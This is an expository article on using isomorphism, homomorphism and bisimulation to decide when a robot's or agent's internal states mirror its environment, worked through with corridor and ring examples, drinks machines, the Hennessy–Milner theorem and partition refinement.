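# Isomorphism and bisimulation as criteria for when an agent's internal state mirrors its environment

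## States, actions, observations and the question of a match

An agent, such as a robot, an animal or a program, has internal states that change as it acts and observes, and the environment it acts on has changing states too. Isomorphism, from algebra, and bisimulation, from theoretical computer science, are two exact criteria for when one system of changing states mirrors another. People in robotics, control theory, cognitive science and machine learning have asked, in looser terms, whether an agent carries a model of its world inside it. Applying the two criteria to an agent and its environment makes that question precise.

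A robot is in a corridor it has never seen, with four places in a row. It can try to move left or right, and its sensor shows green at the leftmost place and white everywhere else. It has no map. *Sensors and Information Spaces* (LaValle, 2020) explains that such a machine has only its initial information, its sensor readings and the record of its own actions to go on. Suppose the robot's memory changes from one state to another as it moves back and forth. Nothing in the memory is green, and nothing in it need lie to the left of anything else, so any likeness to the corridor must be in the way the internal states follow one another.

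In *The Nature of Explanation*, Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that people and animals carry in their heads a "small-scale model" of the world and of their possible actions in it, which they can use to test actions before taking them. By a model, Craik meant a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. One example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a device of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations to give the height of the tide. The model had to resemble the process only in the aspects under consideration, so an exact criterion has to specify those aspects.

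### The environment as a transition system

The corridor and the robot's memory can both be written as deterministic transition systems. A deterministic transition system is a triple (S, A, τ), where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, and τ is a function from S × A to S that gives exactly one next state for each state and action. *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition* (Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle, 2022) starts from a more general definition that uses a set of triples (state, action, next state), so an action may have several possible outcomes or none at all. The system is deterministic when each pair of a state and an action belongs to exactly one triple.

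The model of the environment consists of a set of states X, a set of actions U and a rule f, where f(x, u) is the state that follows when the robot takes action u in state x. Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, count the robot's body as part of the environment, or external system, and treat only the "robot brain", the component that processes observations and chooses actions, as internal.

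The number of states depends on the agent's body as well as its environment, as an example in the 2022 paper by Weinstein and colleagues shows. In a two-by-two grid, a robot that can step up, down, left or right has four possible states. A robot that can only make a quarter turn or step forward has sixteen in the same grid, because its state also includes which of four directions it faces.

The sensor map h is a function from X to a set Y of possible observations, and h(x) is the reading the robot receives in state x. LaValle (2020), in *Sensors*, warns that the state appears in this definition only to model the sensor. The robot never observes x directly. A sensor with a different reading for every state identifies the state, while one that always gives the same reading provides no information about it. Most sensors fall between these extremes.

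The corridor has four states, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, and a move into a wall leaves the state unchanged. Joining the corridor's ends makes a ring of four states, one of them green, where a move right from 4 leads to 1. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) uses both as examples of environments whose structure a robot could in principle recover.

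| State | Sensor shows | Corridor, left | Corridor, right | Ring, left | Ring, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | white | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | white | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | white | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The corridor and the ring have the same states, actions and sensor, and their rules differ in only two of eight entries. In the ring, a move to the left always undoes a move to the right. In the corridor, this depends on where the robot stands. From state 1, moving right and then left returns it to state 1, but moving left and then right takes it to state 2. If the robot knows that it is in one of these two environments, it can find out which by trying to go left from the green place. It then sees green again in the corridor and white in the ring.

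### The robot's side, and the coupling

The internal system is also a transition system. Its states form the set I, and the rule φ changes them. The next internal state is φ(ι, u, y), where ι is the current internal state, u the action and y the observation.

Papers differ on which inputs this rule takes. Sakcak and colleagues (2023) let the internal state change with the observation alone, because they give the robot a policy, a function π that assigns an action to each internal state, so the internal state already determines the action. Weinstein and colleagues include the action to cover a robot whose policy has not yet been chosen. Much of their theory concerns a special case they call exploratory, in which the internal state changes with the action alone.

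Put the two systems together and the result is the coupled system. Its states are pairs (x, ι), one part outside and one inside, and an action u changes both parts at once:

g(x, ι, u) = (f(x, u), φ(ι, u, h(x))).

The environment and the internal state ι each change by their own rule. The environment depends on ι only through the agent's actions, and ι depends on the environment's state x only through the observation h(x).

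A very simple memory shows the equation at work. Let the robot store its last reading and nothing else, so that it has two internal states, G for green and W for white. Together with the corridor this makes a coupled system of eight states. Start the robot at place 3 with W in memory, and have it go left three times and then right once. The pairs run

(3, W) → (2, W) → (1, W) → (1, G) → (2, G).

After the second move, the robot is at the green place with W still in memory, because the update used the reading from the place it was leaving. The third move runs into the wall, so the robot stays where it is and its memory changes to G. The fourth move takes it back to a white place with G still in memory. G is therefore paired with place 1 after the third move and with place 2 after the fourth. The internal state is at best a very poor mirror of the corridor, since it does not determine even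 the colour the robot is about to see.

With a policy in place, the coupled system runs by itself. In Sakcak and colleagues' 2023 version, each round begins with a sensor reading, which changes the internal state. The policy then picks an action based on the new internal state, and the action changes the environment. The starting pair of internal state and environment state therefore determines everything that follows. Without a policy, the actions come from outside the coupled system. Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, describe this as the planner's perspective. This second arrangement suits the question of a match better, because a mirror of a corridor should also capture what going left would do, which a robot that only ever goes right will never learn.

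The robot has difficulty because the exchange of actions and observations between the two systems loses information. As Sakcak and colleagues note, a starting state and a sequence of actions fix the whole history of actions and observations, but that history does not always fix the starting state. In the corridor, the history "white, right, white" fits a robot that began at 2, 3 or 4. Actions can make up for some of the lost information. A robot that already knew the layout could go right three times and be sure of standing at place 4, wherever it began, even if every reading was white. This doesn't work in the ring, because each move shifts all the robot's possible positions round by one, so no two of them ever become the same.

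Naming the robot's internal states "place 1", "place 2" and so on does not by itself connect them to those places. Weinstein and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that designers often build in an assumed correspondence between internal labels and things outside, and then treat it as if it were the robot's own. A meaningful match should survive a renaming of every internal state, which leaves only the pattern of changes and readings to compare. Making this comparison requires a view of both systems at once, which the robot does not have. Weinstein and colleagues set out to determine whether the robot could still check some condition on its own states and readings that guarantees a match.

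### Merging states

An agent's internal state need not reproduce every detail of the environment to mirror it, and an equivalence relation is a way to leave details out. Under such a relation, every state is equivalent to itself, equivalence holds in both directions, and two states equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other. These properties ensure that the relation splits the states into classes that don't overlap. Any sensor defines an equivalence relation in which two states are equivalent when they give the same reading.

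The quotient is the system that results from treating each class as a single state. One class leads to another under an action if some member of the first leads to some member of the second. For example, take the whole numbers, with "add one" as the only action, and the sensor in *Sensors* that shows only whether a number is odd or even. The classes are "even" and "odd", and "add one" takes each to the other, so the quotient reduces infinitely many states to two.

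Merging states by appearance can make a deterministic system nondeterministic. Sorting the corridor by colour gives the classes {1} and {2, 3, 4}. Moving left leads to green from 2 but to white from 3 or 4, so the white class has two possible next states for that action, although the corridor itself is deterministic. Weinstein and colleagues (2022) call an equivalence relation sufficient if states in the same class still share a class after any action they both undergo. They prove that the quotient of a deterministic system is deterministic exactly when the relation is sufficient.

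They illustrate the idea with a Soviet comedy film of the 1970s. Its hero arrives at a flat in Leningrad and believes he is at home in Moscow, because the builders used the same blueprint for both and even his key fits the lock. Treating the two flats as one place is harmless as long as nothing he does there would turn out differently in Moscow. The three white places in the corridor fail this test after a single step if the robot is standing next to the green one.

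### What a match could mean

Saying that an agent has a model of its environment can mean several things. The strictest is isomorphism, which means that the agent's internal states and the moves between them match those of the environment, whatever the states are called. For the corridor, the agent would need four internal states, each paired with a different place, and "left" and "right" would have to move it between internal states just as they move it between the paired places.

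A weaker claim is that the two systems have the same observable behaviour, meaning that from the present pair of states onward, every sequence of actions produces the readings expected from the internal state. Bisimulation makes this claim precise, and it allows the two systems to have different numbers of states. For example, if the green place is painted white, the corridor still has four places, but a single internal state that always goes with the reading "white" is enough to predict everything the robot will observe.

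An internal system can match its environment's behaviour while being much smaller or vastly larger than the environment. As an example of the larger case, Weinstein and colleagues consider a robot with no sensor feedback in the two-by-two grid. They show that a bisimulation links the four-state grid to an infinite tree with a separate state for every possible sequence of moves, so no observation could distinguish the two.

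An agent can predict well on average without its internal state matching its environment. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of a hundred places, still with green only at the left end, and picks each move by tossing a coin. In the long run it spends equal time at every place, so if it always predicts white it will be right 99 times in 100, without any memory. Yet it misses the green end, the one feature that would let it find out where it is. Average accuracy depends on how often each situation occurs, whereas the claims about states and behaviour must hold even in rare situations.

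*ATLAS* (2026), a study of automated scientific discovery, separately scores the models its method finds on whether they recover the structure of the true system and on how similar their dynamics are to that system's. For the second score, the researchers train neural networks to translate the states of the true system into those of the discovered model and back, and they measure the error in both directions. The results on the two criteria broadly agreed, which is encouraging, but the definitions do not guarantee such agreement.

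Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, note that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. They think it unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. Their definition therefore requires that a simple function can recover a simplified state of the world from a network's internals. It leaves the effects of actions, which are the main concern of isomorphism and bisimulation, for later work.

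The lookup table is a problem for matching behaviour as a criterion, as well as for predictive accuracy. If we take its internal state to be the sequence of moves so far, its observable behaviour agrees with the game's for every possible line of play. It has far more states than the game has board positions, because it stores each order of play separately, even when different orders lead to the same position. Denying that the table mirrors the game therefore requires a criterion stricter than matching behaviour.

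## Isomorphism and homomorphism

Isomorphism would exclude the tic-tac-toe table, because it requires the two systems to have equally many states as well as matching moves. Its definition builds on a weaker notion. A homomorphism is a function m from the states of one transition system to the states of another with the same actions, under which moving and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then moving. If the first system has the rule τ₀ and the second the rule τ₁, this means, as Weinstein and colleagues write in the 2024 paper, that

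m(τ₀(s, a)) = τ₁(m(s), a) for every state s and every action a.

Mathematicians draw the equation as a square. The top edge is a move in the first system, the bottom edge is the same move in the second, and the map m runs down both sides. The square commutes if the two routes from the top left corner to the bottom right corner end at the same state. A homomorphism is surjective if every state of the second system is the image of at least one state of the first, and an isomorphism if every state is the image of exactly one.

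### Checking the square by hand

Without its green mark, the ring of four places maps onto a smaller system with two states, "odd" and "even". Either action swaps the two states, and the map m sends each place to the parity of its number.

| Place | Image | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | 4 (even) | 2 (even) |
| 2 | even | 1 (odd) | 3 (odd) |
| 3 | odd | 2 (even) | 4 (even) |
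| 4 | even | 3 (odd) | 1 (odd) |

All eight moves take odd to even or even to odd, as the smaller system requires, so m is a surjective homomorphism.

Sorting the corridor into a left half {1, 2} and a right half {3, 4} does not work. Moving right from place 1 leads to place 2, which is in the left half, but moving right from place 2 leads to place 3, which is in the right half. The two-state system would need two different results for "right" from the same state, but a deterministic rule allows only one.

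No other way of merging places in the corridor gives a homomorphism either, except merging all four. Suppose a homomorphism gives two different places the same image. If the robot moves left from each, the resulting places also share an image. Starting from the place nearer the left wall, the robot reaches 1 first and stays there, so repeated left moves eventually give the pair 1 and 2. Moving right from these gives 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, so all four places have the same image.

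Homomorphism is another form of the sufficiency condition from the previous section. Weinstein and colleagues prove that grouping states by their image under any homomorphism gives a sufficient equivalence. Conversely, for any sufficient equivalence, the map that sends each state to its class is a homomorphism onto the quotient.

### From the environment to the agent

A robot with two internal states cannot be isomorphic to a ring of four places, but it can be a coarse-graining of the ring, as the odd/even system is. The map then goes from the environment to the agent and sends several places to the same internal state.

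There is no homomorphism from this robot to the ring. Under a homomorphism, an action that takes one internal state to another also takes the first state's image to the second's, so no action leads out of the set of images. In the ring, some sequence of moves leads from any place to any other, so the set of images must be the whole ring. Covering the ring takes at least four internal states, which is more than this robot has.

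When an agent has more states than its environment, the homomorphism instead runs from the agent to the environment. A robot that stores its entire sequence of moves has infinitely many internal states, and the function that sends each sequence to the place where it ends is a homomorphism from the memory onto the ring. There is no homomorphism from the ring to the memory, because four moves right return the ring to its starting state but make the stored sequence four moves longer. The tic-tac-toe table is related to its game in the same way.

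*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model by a map from the environment to the agent. A system M models a system X when a surjective map from X to M preserves the transitions between states, so that M leaves out some of the complexity of X. The paper connects this definition to several older ideas, including state aggregation, lumpability and model reduction.

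Their definition also lets the map translate actions, which admits some cases they call trivial. Suppose each of the robot's actions combines a step along the ring with a choice of whether to flick a lamp's switch. A two-state system that tracks only the lamp is then a model of the whole system, although knowing its state doesn't help find the robot. A surjective homomorphism can therefore leave out everything of interest.

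Nor does the existence of a map put the agent in the right state. For an internal rule φ that uses readings as well as actions, the equation becomes

φ(m(x), u, h(x)) = m(f(x, u)).

If this holds and the coupled system starts in a pair (x, m(x)), every later pair has the same form. If it starts in some other pair, the agent's state may never come to match the environment's. Suppose a robot's memory is an exact copy of the ring, changes only with the robot's actions, and starts one place away from the robot's true position. The error will then persist forever. In the corridor, three moves left would bring both the robot and the position in its copied memory to the wall, so the two would match.

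### Readings and symmetries

The equation for m does not involve what the robot sees, so it has a trivial solution. If the agent has a single internal state that no action changes, m can send every state of the environment to it. Both routes around the square then end at that state, so the one-state system is a homomorphic image of every environment. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) models agents and environments using coalgebra, a branch of mathematics for describing how systems behave. It makes a similar point about systems without inputs or outputs, which all look the same from outside and so all map to a single state.

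The remedy is to assign a reading h′(ι) to each internal state ι and require that h′(m(x)) = h(x). The one-state agent then fails in any environment with two colours. In the corridor with a green end, only an isomorphic copy meets this requirement, because merging any of the corridor's states collapses them all into one.

Whether the two-state agent passes in the ring depends on which places are green. If only place 1 is green, the agent fails, because its state "odd" would have to be green for place 1 and white for place 3. If places 1 and 3 are both green, it passes, and its two states are enough to predict every colour the robot will see.

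Isomorphism has a different weakness, which is that two isomorphic systems may match in more than one way. For example, rotating the unmarked ring so that every place goes to its right-hand neighbour maps the ring to itself, and the square still commutes for both actions. There are four such rotations, including the one that leaves every place fixed. A reflection doesn't qualify because it exchanges left and right, and a homomorphism has to match each action with itself.

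If the robot's memory is a copy of the unmarked ring, no move or reading determines which internal state corresponds to place 1. The robot that was off by one place tracks its position correctly under one of the other pairings. Painting one place green removes the ambiguity, because that place must correspond to the internal state whose reading is green, and the moves then determine the other three pairs.

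Weinstein and colleagues call an environment chiral when every sufficient merging that respects the readings leaves all its states separate. They prove that an environment with a symmetry of this kind is never chiral. An environment without symmetries can also fail to be chiral. For example, the unmarked corridor has no symmetry, because place 1 is the only place where a move left changes nothing. But merging all four of its places loses no information about readings.

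### What the moves add to a labelling

Four internal states can be paired one-to-one with four places in 24 ways. Isomorphism also requires the moves to agree. A memory built like the ring does not match the corridor under any of the 24 pairings, because the corridor has a place where "left" changes nothing and the ring has no such place.

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, give an example in which an agent can change its colour. In one world the colours cycle from red to green to blue, and in another from red to blue to green. The two worlds have the same states and can produce the same still images, but the same action has different effects. The researchers prove that a representation which fits the moves of one world will fail in others that could have produced the same set of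 images. To tell such worlds apart, a learner needs transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation.

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on images from a grid world where position and colour both wrap around, so that a step past the last column leads to the first. The network's internal states matched the positions and colours approximately one to one, and they preserved steps within the grid well, but not the wrapping. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues repeated the experiment for position alone and then trained a second network on transitions to learn what each action does to the internal states. This recovered the cyclic movement, at least approximately.

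Higgins and colleagues point out a loophole. If the map from world states to internal states is one-to-one and onto, the equation can be used to define the agent's moves. The effect of an action on an internal state is then defined by taking the corresponding world state, applying the action there and mapping the result to an internal state. Every one-to-one labelling passes the test this way. The requirement that moves agree rules anything out only if the agent's own rule is given independently, by how its internal states actually change.

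### When the agent's actions form an algebra

Higgins and colleagues stated their condition for actions that form a group. A group requires every action to be available in every state and to have an inverse that undoes it wherever the agent started. Walls and actions such as eating something violate the second requirement. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2025) extends the condition to such cases.

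Two courses of action count as the same here if they lead to the same end state from every starting state. In a two-by-two grid that wraps around, this leaves four distinct actions: stay put, change row, change column, or change both. Adding one wall raises the number to 26 if a blocked move leaves the agent where it is, and to 59 if blocked moves are unavailable. The agent can still get back from any move, but the way back now depends on where it started. The ring has four distinct actions and the corridor has 18, so a wall can make the structure of the actions much richer without adding any places.

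In their set-up, each world state produces an observation, and the observation determines an internal state. If m is the map that combines these two steps, then Dean and colleagues require that

m(a ∗ w) = a ∗ m(w) for every world state w and every action a,

where a acts on the world on the left-hand side and on the agent's representation on the right. This is the commuting square again. Using category theory, they show that the equation keeps its form when some actions have no inverse. When some actions are unavailable in some states, it becomes a family of equations of the same form. A representation can therefore satisfy the condition even in a world where the agent does things it cannot undo.

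However, making the internal state depend only on the present observation severely restricts the possible representations. The three white places in the corridor give the same observation, so they would have to share an internal state. By the earlier argument, all four places would then share it, leaving only the useless one-state representation. A robot in the corridor needs memory to do better. Dean and colleagues confine their theory to discrete, fully observable worlds that only the agent changes, and they list partial observability among the open questions. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could resolve such ambiguities in practice by active sensing.

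### Distinctions that no observation could reveal

Some difficulties with isomorphism remain even with memory. A ring of eight places, green at 1 and 5, can be mapped onto the ring of four places, green at 1, by sending places 5 to 8 to places 1 to 4 and keeping the numbers of places 1 to 4. This map is a surjective homomorphism that preserves the colours. A robot that starts at place 1 in either ring will therefore see the same colours after the same moves, however long it explores.

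A four-state memory can be isomorphic to the smaller ring but never to the larger one. Whether the robot meets the criterion thus depends on a fact about its surroundings that it cannot discover. Weinstein and colleagues note more generally that a robot can find out whether its internal system is as small as possible, but cannot know this about the environment.

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* raises the further objection that an environment is necessarily more complex than the brain inside it. The brain therefore cannot be a structural copy of the environment, and the relevant criterion is whether the two systems produce the same observations.

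The additional states could be useful if the environment changed. If somebody painted place 5 white, a robot with an eight-state copy would only have to correct one reading, while a robot with four states would have to rebuild its memory. But while the paint stays the same, the robot does just as well with four states. Bisimulation requires only that related states agree in their readings and remain related after every move, so it accepts the four-state memory in both rings.

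## Bisimulation

A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems. It can pair one state with several states in the other system, whereas a homomorphism gives every state of one system exactly one image in the other. Paired states must give the same reading, and if an action can take either one to a new state, the same action must be able to take the other to a state paired with that new state. The general definition allows the same action to have different results, as it can in the programs and machines for which computer scientists developed the idea.

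### Forth and back

Sangiorgi (2012), in *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, starts from labelled transition systems, in which an action may have several possible results in a given state, or none. A relation R between the states of two such systems is a bisimulation if two conditions hold whenever R pairs s with t:

- Forth: if action a can take s to s′, then a can take t to some t′ that R pairs with s′.
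- Back: if action a can take t to t′, then a can take s to some s′ that R pairs with t′.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs them. Sangiorgi's systems have no sensor, so an observer can learn only which actions are possible. *Bisimulation* (van Eijck, 2006) gives a version for use in logic that adds a third condition, that paired states carry the same labels. For an agent and its environment, the labels are the sensor readings.

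One of Sangiorgi's examples shows how to find a bisimulation. The first system has two states, with action a leading from P1 to P2 and action b leading back. The second has three states, with a leading from Q1 to Q2, b from Q2 to Q3, and a from Q3 to Q2. Both systems alternate a and b forever, but they are not isomorphic because they have different numbers of states. Pairing P1 with Q1 and P2 with Q2 is not enough for a bisimulation, because b takes P2 to P1 and Q2 to Q3, so P1 must also be paired with Q3. No further pairs are needed, since a takes P1 and Q3 to P2 and Q2, which are already paired. Checking single moves from each pair is enough to show that the systems match over sequences of any length.

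In a deterministic system every action has exactly one result in every state, so there is only one possible answer to each move and the forth and back conditions coincide. Weinstein and colleagues therefore use a simpler definition for an environment state x₀ and an internal state ι₀. There must be a relation R such that

- R pairs x₀ with ι₀,
- if R pairs x with ι, then h(x) = h′(ι), where h′ assigns a reading to each internal state, and
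- if R pairs x with ι, then R also pairs the states that follow them under any action u.

Under this definition, x₀ and ι₀ are bisimilar exactly when every sequence of actions gives the same readings from both. If they are bisimilar, the third condition ensures that the states still match after any sequence of actions. Conversely, if the readings always agree, the set of all pairs reachable from (x₀, ι₀) by a sequence of actions is a bisimulation.

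If a homomorphism m preserves readings, the set of all pairs (x, m(x)) is a bisimulation. But a bisimulation need not be a function. Kavvos (2026), in *Relational Dualities and Bisimulation*, calls functionality "incidental to the idea of bisimulation", and the rings below include two bisimilar systems with no homomorphism in either direction.

### A choice made too early

Sangiorgi's lectures introduce bisimulation with an office drinks machine. A customer inserts a coin, presses the tea or coffee button and collects the drink, and the machine is then ready for the next customer. The machine breaks, and its replacement is faulty. Inserting a coin puts the replacement in one of two states, and the customer cannot choose which. In one state only the tea button works, and in the other only the coffee button works.

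Both machines allow the same sequences of actions, such as coin, tea, collect tea, coin, coffee, collect coffee. Computer scientists call these sequences traces. Two systems with the same traces are trace equivalent, so by this standard the replacement is as good as the original. But a customer who wants coffee from the replacement may find that only the tea button works.

Bisimulation distinguishes the two machines. Suppose some bisimulation pairs their starting states. Inserting a coin can take the faulty machine to its tea-only state. The original can match this move only by going to the state where both buttons work, so the bisimulation must also pair these two states. But the original can now accept "coffee" and the faulty machine cannot, so no such bisimulation exists.

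Bisimilar states always have the same traces, because the forth and back conditions let either system copy any sequence of the other's steps, one at a time. Katoen and Noll's *Strong Bisimulation* calls bisimilarity strictly finer than trace equivalence, meaning that it also distinguishes some states that have the same traces. The early choice of drink cannot occur in a deterministic system, so the two notions coincide there.

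Bisimilarity also requires more than each system being able to copy the other. A relation that satisfies only the forth condition is a simulation. For example, suppose one drinks machine works and another sometimes swallows the coin and stops. The unreliable machine can copy everything the working one does, provided the coin always goes through. The working machine can copy the unreliable one too, because a stopped machine makes no further moves to copy. Each therefore simulates the other, but they are not bisimilar.

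A game shows the difference. An attacker makes a move in either system, and a defender must answer with the same action in the other system or lose. Noll and Thiemann (2025), in *Concurrency Theory*, state the theorem that two states are bisimilar exactly when the defender can always avoid losing. The attacker may switch systems between moves, so it can win by letting the unreliable machine swallow a coin and then pressing a button on the working machine, which the defender can't match on the unreliable one.

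### Where the idea came from

Simulation came before bisimulation. According to decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025), the British computer scientist Robin Milner set out the notion in a handwritten memo of 1970. Milner had noticed that programmers often store data in an unnatural form for speed, while still thinking in terms of the natural one. For example, a program might keep text in arrays of characters, although its author thinks of strings. Milner wanted to describe exactly how the real program simulates "the ideal program that never got written". Once a simulation is established, a proof that the ideal program is correct shows that the real one is correct too. Simulation is an adaptation of weak homomorphism, an older notion from algebra.

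David Park arrived at bisimulation in 1981 in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*. Its abstract describes a general method for proving equivalences "derived from Milner's notion of 'simulation'". Johan van Benthem had already defined the same relation in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, in his 1976 doctoral thesis. *A meta-modal logic for bisimulations* (2025) describes him as the pioneer of the notion, which he called "p-relations".

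*Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011) adds set theory as a third field in which people discovered bisimulation at about the same time. In all three fields, they were looking for a relation between homomorphism, which seemed too weak, and isomorphism, which seemed too strong. Someone comparing an agent's internal state with its environment faces much the same problem.

### The largest bisimulation

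Two systems can have many bisimulations between them. The empty relation is always one, because it contains no pair that could violate a condition. The union of all the bisimulations is always the largest. If the union pairs s with t, then some bisimulation R also pairs them. Every move from either state can therefore be matched by a move from the other so that R pairs the resulting states. The union contains R, so it pairs those states too. The union is therefore a bisimulation, and it pairs exactly the bisimilar states.

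Within a single system, this largest bisimulation is an equivalence relation, because pairing every state with itself is a bisimulation, and reversing the pairs of a bisimulation or chaining two bisimulations together gives another. We can therefore merge bisimilar states to form a quotient. In a deterministic system, bisimilarity is the coarsest sufficient equivalence that respects the readings. An environment is chiral, in the sense of the previous section, exactly when no two of its states are bisimilar.

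This definition seems circular, because two states are bisimilar if their moves lead to bisimilar states. Noll and Thiemann resolve this by describing bisimilarity as a greatest fixed point. Let F be the function that takes a relation R and returns all pairs of states that have the same reading and where, for every move from either state, the other has a move such that the two resulting states form a pair in R. A bisimulation is a relation R contained in F(R), and bisimilarity is the largest relation with F(R) = R.

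In the corridor, the smallest solution is the empty relation, which would mean that no place is bisimilar even to itself. F maps the empty relation to itself because every place has moves, and matching a move requires a pair in the relation. The largest solution instead counts a pair as bisimilar unless some finite sequence of moves reveals a difference, at least in systems like the corridor where each action has finitely many results.

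### Statements about what can happen next

Another way to compare two states is to ask which statements are true of them. The statements in question come from a simple modal language. It has a statement for each reading, such as "green", and it allows "not", "and" and "or". If φ is a statement in this language, then so is ⟨a⟩φ, which means that action a can lead to a state where φ is true. For the working drinks machine, the statement

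⟨coin⟩(⟨tea⟩true and ⟨coffee⟩true)

is true, since a coin can lead to a state where both buttons work. It is false for the replacement.

Van Eijck proves that bisimilar states satisfy the same statements. The proof is by induction on the length of the statement. Suppose s and t are bisimilar and ⟨a⟩φ is true in s. Then a can take s to some s′ where φ is true. By the forth condition, a can take t to a state t′ that is bisimilar to s′. Because φ is shorter than ⟨a⟩φ, by the induction hypothesis it has the same truth value in s′ and t′, so ⟨a⟩φ is true in t. The back condition gives the other direction.

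Conversely, by the Hennessy–Milner theorem, states that satisfy the same statements are bisimilar if both systems are image-finite. A system is image-finite if each action has only finitely many possible results in each state.

To prove it, suppose s and t satisfy the same statements, and a can take s to s′. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the states to which a can take t. There is at least one, because ⟨a⟩true holds of s and so also of t. If none of them satisfied the same statements as s′, then for each uᵢ there would be a statement ψᵢ true of s′ and false of uᵢ. Then ⟨a⟩(ψ₁ and … and ψₙ) would be true of s and false of t, a contradiction. So some uᵢ satisfies the same statements as s′, and moving from t to uᵢ matches the move from s to s′. If a could take t to infinitely many states, the combined statement would be infinitely long, which the language does not allow.

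The theorem fails without this condition. For example, suppose one machine's start button can lead to any of infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where state n allows exactly n further presses before the machine stops. A second machine has all these states and one more, which allows presses forever. Any single statement describes only a fixed number of moves, and for that many moves the endless state behaves like a numbered state with enough presses left. The machines therefore satisfy the same statements. But they are not bisimilar, because if the second machine enters its endless state, the first can match this only by entering some state n, and it will stop after n presses.

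Deterministic systems always meet the finiteness condition, so two places in a robot's deterministic environment are bisimilar exactly when every statement such as "going left twice would show green" is either true of both or false of both.

Van Eijck also cites van Benthem's theorem that any first-order statement whose truth never changes between bisimilar states is equivalent to one in the modal language. The modal language therefore leaves out only first-order statements whose truth can differ between bisimilar states. One example is the statement that four moves to the right lead back to the same state, which is true in a ring of four places and false in a ring of eight. The two rings are bisimilar if the green marks are suitably spaced, so the modal language cannot express this statement.

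### Splitting the corridor into classes

Partition refinement finds the bisimilar states of a finite system. Van Eijck's version starts by grouping states with the same reading into classes. Each round then splits any class in which the same action takes two members to different classes. The method stops when a round splits nothing. It runs as follows on the corridor with the green left end.

| Round | Classes | Reason for the split |
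|---|---|---|
| Start | {1}, {2, 3, 4} | Place 1 is green and the rest are white |
| 1 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} | Left leads from 2 to {1}, but from 3 and 4 to {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | Left leads from 3 to {2}, but from 4 to {3, 4} |
| 3 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | No split is possible |

So no two places in the corridor are bisimilar, although three of them look the same. Two places still share a class after k rounds if no sequence of k or fewer moves leads from them to different readings. Places 3 and 4 separate only in the second round because the robot must go left twice to see a difference, finding green if it started at 3 and white if it started at 4.

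Every round except the last adds at least one class, so a system with n states needs at most n rounds. Hopcroft's algorithm for finite automata, which van Eijck cites, needs a number of steps proportional to n log n.

Weinstein and colleagues prove a general result that covers the corridor. No two states are bisimilar if exactly one state gives a certain reading, the robot can get from any state to any other, and no action takes two different states to the same third state. In the corridor, "right" takes places 3 and 4 both to place 4, which the last condition permits because 4 is one of the two.

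In the proof, the robot starts from whichever of two different states is nearer the unique reading and follows a shortest route there. It then repeats the same actions from the other state. If the two paths never meet, only the first ends at the unique reading, so the states are not bisimilar. If the paths did meet, then by the second condition the robot would have stood still on one of them at the step where they met. Leaving out that step would give that path's starting state a route shorter than its shortest one, which is impossible.

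The second condition is necessary. Suppose an environment has two white places and one green place. Both actions lead from either white place to the green one. From the green place, "left" leads to one white place and "right" leads to the other. The robot can get from anywhere to anywhere, but the two white places are bisimilar.

### Histories that come to the same thing

Partition refinement resembles the method for reducing a finite automaton to the smallest equivalent one. A finite automaton is a deterministic transition system with finitely many states, a starting state and two readings, "accept" and "reject". The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, gives the smallest automaton for a set of input sequences without starting from a larger one. Two sequences are equivalent if they lead to the same verdict and still do when any further inputs are added to both. A finite automaton can recognise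 the set exactly when this equivalence has finitely many classes. These classes are the states of the smallest such automaton, and any other automaton of that size for the same set is isomorphic to it.

If "accept" means "green", the corridor with a robot starting at place 1 is a finite automaton. The sequences "left" and "right, left" are equivalent, because both end at place 1. The infinitely many sequences of moves fall into four equivalence classes, whose shortest members are the empty sequence and one, two and three moves right.

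Weinstein and colleagues prove a version for environments with any set of readings, provided the robot can get from any state to any other. Merging all sequences of actions that give the same reading, and continue to do so after any further actions, produces a system isomorphic to the environment with its bisimilar states merged. If the environment is chiral, the system is isomorphic to the environment itself. The theorem applies to infinite sets of sequences, so it does not by itself give a method a robot could carry out.

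Bisimulation clarifies the case of the tic-tac-toe lookup table. If each state of the table is read as the current board, two orders of play that lead to the same board are bisimilar, because they allow the same continuations, and merging the table's bisimilar states produces the game. The table therefore contains the game's structure many times over, which is a more precise objection than calling it a mere list.

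### Rings and covering spaces

The map from the ring of eight places, green at 1 and 5, onto the ring of four preserves colours, so pairing each place with its image gives a bisimulation. An agent that starts at either of two paired places cannot tell from any sequence of moves which ring it is in. Partition refinement on the larger ring stops with the classes {1, 5}, {2, 6}, {3, 7} and {4, 8}, and the moves between these classes are those of the smaller ring. Bisimulation does not allow partial matches, so painting place 5 white destroys the match. Measuring how closely two systems match requires a bisimulation distance.

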